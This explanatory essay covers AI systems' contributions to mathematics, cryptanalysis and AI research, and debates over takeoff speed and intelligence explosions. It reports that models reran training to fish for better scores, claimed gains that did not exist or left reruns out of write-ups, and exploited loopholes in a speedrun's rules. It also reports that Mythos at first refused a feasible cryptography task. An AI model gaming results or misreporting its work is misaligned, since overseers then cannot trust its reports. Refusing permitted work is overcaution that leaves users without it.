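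Earlier researchers had come very close. In 1995, David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published an algorithm that runs in linear time on average but makes random choices. In 2000, Bernard Chazelle found one without random choices that exceeds linear time by a factor of at most about four for any network that could exist. Two years later, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but nobody knew how fast that was. The new result implies that their algorithm already ran in linear time.

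The model settled a question that experts had left open for decades, but it started from a nearly complete answer. The result is theoretically important but will probably speed up very little software.

### Sixty hours against two years

HAWK is a digital signature scheme (a way of proving who sent a message) designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

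HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they didn't know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. One copy of Mythos dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. PostQuantum.com (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

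Comparing 60 hours with two years exaggerates the model's advantage. The reviewers had other candidates to examine, and nobody knows how many hours they spent on HAWK. Reviewers have also found serious flaws late without AI. In an earlier round of the same standards effort, a candidate called SIKE turned out to be breakable on a laptop in an hour. Human reviewers might have found HAWK's weakness too, so Mythos may only have brought the discovery forward by months or years.

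Anthropic had a similar success with AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Mythos found an attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It refused to try at first, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the known attacks. A researcher told it to look for new ideas and later rejected its suggestion to switch to another cipher. The attack depended on both instructions, though neither required any knowledge of cryptography.

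| Case | From the model | From people during the work | From earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release | Ideas and proofs | A list of problems, usually one prompt each | The problems and known methods |
| Minimum spanning tree | The main ideas | Checking and simplifying | Algorithms that were nearly linear |
| HAWK | The symmetry, the attack and a program to test it | The software for running the agents, and advice on organising the work | A proof that such a symmetry would allow an attack |
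| AES | The new attack | Encouragement, and several hundred hours of learning and checking | A long series of similar attacks |

These cases are good evidence that one model, with very little help, can find a step that a whole field has missed, but they don't show that any particular model was essential. OpenAI announced its ten results within days of Anthropic's attack on HAWK. If each company's model could have solved the other's problems, removing one model would only have delayed the answers.

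### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could make a discovery in AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing baseline and asked each to invent a training technique that would beat it. Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), which would cost $6,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

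The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet. Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although its write-up claimed that it did.

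Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would improve their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. If chance typically moves each result up or down by one point, the best of ten runs with a useless change will look about 1.5 points better than it should. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing, so people had to check everything, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

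Two newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. So the models had trouble both finding a new idea and implementing a known one.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. SDPO is a published success in a field where most ideas fail, and many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. Fable 5 may also have been handicapped. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so the company's own staff may have access to a more capable system.

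### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents a more open-ended task. They took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

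The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven team collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Even so, the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents abandoned those ideas after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

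The agents also made poor use of criticism. A separate AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human experts found and never recommended accepting any draft, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when it worked on the second question with different software, except that it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

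Bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the papers had serious faults and the AI reviewer also found many of them. The graders may still have been biased, since they knew that AI had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers had also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near.

The small number of tests is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's test and these two papers cover only three research tasks. If AI succeeded at such tasks at the same rate as on OpenAI's list of mathematics problems, one in eleven, it would fail all three about 75 per cent of the time. Three failures therefore can't show that AI is worse at AI research than at mathematics. How the agents failed is more informative. They dropped good ideas too early and didn't change course when reviewers found serious faults.

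### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Mythos made similar mistakes in cryptography, where it at first refused to work on AES and one copy dismissed the idea behind the HAWK attack. Such mistakes do less damage when answers are easy to check, because another copy can try the rejected idea and prove that it works.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a clear test of success, such as whether a proof is valid. In open-ended work, researchers have to decide what counts as a good answer and whether an approach is worth continuing.

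Besides making models easier to train, quick checks make an unreliable system useful. If the system gives ten wrong answers for every right one and each takes a minute to check, someone can find the right one in eleven minutes.

The same system could be nearly worthless when its results take a long time to check. Anthropic's researchers could run the HAWK attack and see that it worked. But nobody can run the AES attack, which requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Checking eleven candidates like that would have taken them most of a year. Mythos had taken only a week to find the attack, so even an instant discovery would have shortened the project only from about five weeks to four. Neither researcher was an expert, so cryptographers would have checked it faster, but the number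 of cryptographers is limited.

Progress on Epoch AI's test was harder to verify than its numerical score suggested, because each score required a training run and depended partly on luck, and the models could raise it without discovering anything. The reliability of a check and the compute it needs therefore matter as much as whether one exists.

AI does better at AI research when results can be checked quickly. In one contest, people try to train a small image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a new record, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve on the old one. As the title suggests, Fable 5 was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the rules, so even quick checks need to be strict.

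AI reviewers might make open-ended work easier to check. If they could reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgements to train better research agents. The reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected every draft, and all the drafts were bad. This doesn't show that it can recognise good research, because a reviewer that rejected everything regardless of quality would have done just as well.

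### From proofs to better AI

The successes in mathematics weaken Hanson's argument that progress depends on a steady supply of small insights from a large community. Mathematicians had supplied the problems and most of the methods, but the models then found new ideas without further help from the community. The same may be possible in any field where most of the knowledge is published and answers are easy to check.

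AI research meets the first condition better than the second. A mathematician can prove that an algorithm is fast without running it, but nobody can yet prove how well a new training method will work on a large model. Researchers have to try it, which takes chips and time. Much of the mathematics also has no direct use in AI. For example, a linear-time algorithm for spanning trees does not make training cheaper.

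Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at the other work, either. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject and finds that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had supplied the main ideas for the spanning-tree algorithm.

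How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress can come from verifiable tasks alone. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect AI to bring rapid gains in efficiency, because efficiency is easy to measure, but doubt that these gains would lead to explosive progress. They could under Forethought's argument for a software explosion, because greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But the extra AI researchers would have the same weaknesses as the existing ones, so they would speed up the verifiable work and still need people to choose the questions and judge the answers.

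Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI companies may not need agents that can do whole research projects. A company can give the verifiable work to AI and leave the open-ended decisions to its staff. Anthropic already works roughly this way, which is compatible with both its faster progress and the failures in these tests.

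## Does a small contribution by one system mean a slow takeoff?

While people still choose the research questions and judge the answers, any one AI system adds only modestly to everyone else's work. This small contribution is also compatible with a very fast takeoff, though Hanson's case for the division of labour makes a slow one seem the natural inference. The speed depends more on how quickly the contribution grows, and on how fast everyone else is improving, than on its current size.

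### Slightly worse systems come first

The most persuasive argument for a slow takeoff is in *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a very powerful one that affects the economy and research almost as much. The extremely powerful AI will then replace something nearly as good in a world that has already changed, so no single system will account for the whole change. The same applies to self-improvement, because an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before one that excels at it.

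Christiano also proposed a measure, under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the debate that followed.

A "slow" takeoff by this measure is still quite fast. Suppose economic growth starts at 3 per cent a year and the growth rate itself doubles every year. The first four-year doubling ends about four years after the acceleration begins, just as the first one-year doubling starts. That is roughly the boundary between slow and fast, so a slow takeoff could take about six years to go from ordinary growth to an economy that has doubled in a single year. Bostrom used the words differently. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)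 explains, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes or days. Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can) argues from history that positive feedback loops are common, but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world around them. Sudden leaps are rare too. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of earlier progress. It also doubts that easy copying makes AI special, because a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that already had many copies.

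This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before expecting an explosion. But AI Impacts said it would find the argument for an explosion strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth. Researchers have since built such models, and in several of them AI research could sustain its own acceleration under some plausible assumptions but not others. The base rate is also weaker evidence about a loop in which AI does most of the work, because most historical loops depended on human workers.

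### From technology to impact

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage. His main objection was that a forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology can have less than 10 per cent of the impact. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An almost-critical version of the first nuclear reactor did exist, but only an hour before the critical one.

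Research can have a threshold of this kind, as Amdahl's law shows. Suppose AI does its part of the work 1,000 times as fast as people. If it can do everything, research runs 1,000 times as fast. If it can do only 95 per cent of the work and people do the rest, research runs about 20 times as fast. An earlier system with 95 per cent of the abilities would therefore have about 2 per cent of the effect. Christiano could fairly reply that a 20-fold speedup would already have transformed the world.

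Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the difference between chimpanzees and humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. He argued that AI companies should find such improvements earlier because they work directly on making their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department. Sales leap once it sets one up, but few companies would make that mistake. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that small changes to a mind can open up many new fields at once, and that AI developers might come across such a change.

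Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected. Weak coding assistants came before strong ones, and AI companies used each version in their own work. This doesn't rule out a later threshold, and Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the economic measure is stronger. He expects world output to stay close to its trend until an AI powerful enough to ignore human institutions appears and, he thinks, probably kills everyone. Before then, regulation and slow adoption will hide much of what AI can do. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval and manufacturing take months. Companies may also keep their best systems for their own research, so progress could accelerate inside laboratories before it affects the economy. Anthropic's recent acceleration is a small-scale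 example, since METR needed the company's internal data to study it properly. Economic output could therefore be one of the last places where a fast takeoff becomes visible.

### Arrival and aftermath

People who argue about "fast takeoff" often mean different things by it. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) separates two hypotheses. *Sudden emergence* means general AI arrives abruptly, after a long period in which AI systems had little effect. *Explosive aftermath* means capabilities increase very rapidly once general AI exists.

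Sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath could each happen without the other. Christiano's argument that slightly worse systems come first counts mainly against sudden emergence, and the gradual improvement of language models since 2018 supports it. The argument gives much less reason to doubt an explosive aftermath. If a mediocre self-improver leads to a good one within a year and to an excellent one six months later, progress is explosive even though each system has a slightly worse predecessor.

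### A small share can grow quickly

Suppose a system contributes 5 units of effort to AI progress, while everyone else contributes a constant 100. If the system's contribution doubles every six months, it matches everyone else's in about 2.2 years. If it doubles every three years, that takes about 13 years. The starting share is the same in both cases, a little under 5 per cent.

The starting share matters much less than the doubling time. A system that starts at half a unit and doubles its contribution every six months matches everyone else's in 3.8 years, slightly sooner than one that starts at 40 units and doubles every three years.

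The next table follows the system that starts at 5 units and doubles every six months.

| Years from the start | System's contribution | Total effort | System's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 105 | 5 per cent |
| 1 | 20 | 120 | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 44 per cent |
| 3 | 320 | 420 | 76 per cent |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,380 | 93 per cent |

The system's growth rate never changes, but total effort is only 14 per cent higher after the first year and more than eleven times as high three years later. After the first year, an observer could reasonably conclude that AI was making little difference.

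Some measures of AI's share have grown quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is a share of tasks, so it doesn't mean that AI's contribution to progress grew 26-fold. The easiest tasks probably came first, and the share can't quadruple from 26 per cent without passing 100. Still, the small March figure would have been a poor basis for forecasting the August one.

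AI's contribution could keep growing after it reached 100 per cent of tasks, because a company could then run more copies or faster ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's present computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands. But shortages of compute for experiments could make research output grow far less than the number of workers.

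The example also assumes that everyone else's effort stays constant. If that effort doubled every 18 months, the system would need about 3.2 years to reach crossover. If it doubled every six months, the system would never reach crossover or supply more than 5 per cent of the work, even though total effort would quadruple every year.

### Fast progress without a dominant system

Several companies can speed one another up even if none could keep accelerating alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) analyses this with a number that must exceed one before improvements build on themselves. The product of elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues calculate has the same threshold. The paper shows that shared improvements can push the number above one for a whole research community while it stays below one for each member. The community can cross this threshold before anyone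 notices an acceleration.

Suppose there are three equal companies. Each 1 per cent improvement at one of them leads to a further 0.6 per cent there and 0.3 per cent at each of the other two, which copy the method or buy the product. One company's improvements would shrink if it worked alone, because each would be only 60 per cent as large as the last. But if all three improve by 1 per cent, each gains a further 0.6 per cent from its own work and 0.6 per cent from its rivals', or 1.2 per cent in total. Each round of improvements is therefore 20 per cent larger than the last.

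No company dominates this takeoff, and each gets half of every improvement the other two make. If greater secrecy halved what each company gained from its rivals, the total would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 and the acceleration would fade. So the division of labour that keeps any one system's share small can make the whole community accelerate.

### How suddenly AI could take over the work

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) treats the length of the transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress separately from how much progress speeds up during it. The transition begins when 1 per cent more AI labour adds a tenth as much to the pace of progress as 1 per cent more human labour, and ends when it adds nine tenths as much. Forethought says these thresholds are arbitrary.

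If everyone else in the doubling example is human and the two kinds of effort add together, the system passes these limits at 10 and 90 units. Growing from 10 to 90 units takes just over three doublings, which is about 19 months for the fast-growing system and 9.5 years for the slow-growing one. Forethought thinks the real transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and that progress could become two to a hundred times as fast during it.

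A short transition doesn't have to bring a large speed-up. AI could take over nearly all research work within a year, and research might still go only twice as fast, because experiments would take time. Forethought cites very speculative estimates that software progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast when AI first takes over the research. People interviewed about chip design thought an AI designer working 100 times as fast as humans might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the next year.

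Forethought expects AI to take over software work first and chip production last, and it expects the transition to be most sudden in software and least sudden in chip production. However, a large jump in software could help AI automate chip technology and chip production much faster, so a slow start in those two areas doesn't guarantee a slow transition.

### Delays in the loop

Small contributions by individual systems can still add up to fast progress if new systems arrive often. Suppose each new system makes researchers 20 per cent more productive than the one before. Going back to the previous system would cut a project's output by about 17 per cent, whether the project builds one system a year or one a month. After a year, though, researchers would be almost nine times as productive as at the start if new systems came monthly, compared with only 1.2 times if they came yearly.

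Generation time also determines whether growth could reach infinity at a finite date. In the usual equations, any growth faster than exponential does, but Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at the rate dA/dt = A². It becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the improvements instead arrive in generations that each take one unit, and each adds the square of the current capability, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and then passes three million in the fifth generation. A eventually grows faster than any exponential, but it is finite after every generation.

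To reach infinity by a given date, a system would have to go through infinitely many generations before then. That is possible only if the lengths of the generations add up to a finite total. Generations of 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on would fit into two years, but generations of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not, because their total length grows without limit. The gain per generation can be small, since adding one unit each time would be enough if infinitely many generations fitted into the available time.

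Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, the second takes six, and all later ones take three, which is about how long it now takes to train a leading model. After two years, capability is 16 times its starting level, whereas it would be infinite if generation times kept halving. After that it increases 16-fold every year.

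Delays therefore limit the speed, but the limit may be very high. Ord considers it plausible that growth would rise from today's exponential to a much faster one, stay there for a while and then level off. If each generation brought a larger gain than the last, growth could keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time.

Some loops are much shorter than a training run. An AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds, for example, but Ord expects the gains from such changes to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, which would show how close they are to the limit.

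### From three years to newer forecasts

In 2023, Tom Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last, counting from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median was about three years, with a 25 per cent chance of less than one year and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

He guessed that at the start of this period, AI research would be only about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In his simulations, that help still shortened the whole transition by a factor of about 2.5, because the speed-up kept growing as AI took over more of the research. As in the doubling example, the small early contribution was a poor guide to the total effect.

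The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Davidson made it before AI agents did much of the programming at leading AI companies, when he doubted that AI could readily do even 1 per cent of the economy's tasks. Newer forecasts start from milestones in AI research instead. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind AI 2027, predicted when AI would fully automate coding and when it would become much better than the best humans at virtually everything. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point.

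*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, reports the project's estimate that it would take 1.5 years to go from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes that the developer uses its computing power as usual and faces no regulation. Later versions of the model also include the time needed to train a system before new methods take effect, which makes very short takeoffs less likely.

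Fully automated coding is probably a later starting point than automating 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, so the fall from three years to 1.5 doesn't show that forecasters now expect takeoff to be twice as fast. Both figures also depend on many parameters that the forecasters had to guess.

### Share and growth together

The last table compares four systems, each adding to a constant 100 units of effort from everyone else. A small contribution is 5 units and a large one is 50, or a third of the total. Fast growth means doubling every six months, and slow growth means doubling every three years.

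The small, fast-growing system raises total effort tenfold more than ten years sooner than the large, slow-growing one. Progress would rise by less than effort, because ideas get harder to find and experiments take time. If everyone else's effort also doubled every six months, total effort would grow tenfold in under two years in all four cases.

| System's share and its growth | Draws level with everyone else | Total effort is ten times as high | Likely course of takeoff |
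|---|---|---|---|
| Small, slow | 13 years | 23 years | Slow, unless others speed up |
| Small, fast | 2.2 years | 3.8 years | Fast, after a start that is easy to overlook |
| Large, slow | 3 years | 14 years | Gradual, although the system matters a great deal from the start |
| Large, fast | 6 months | 2.4 years | Fast, with one system soon doing most of the work |
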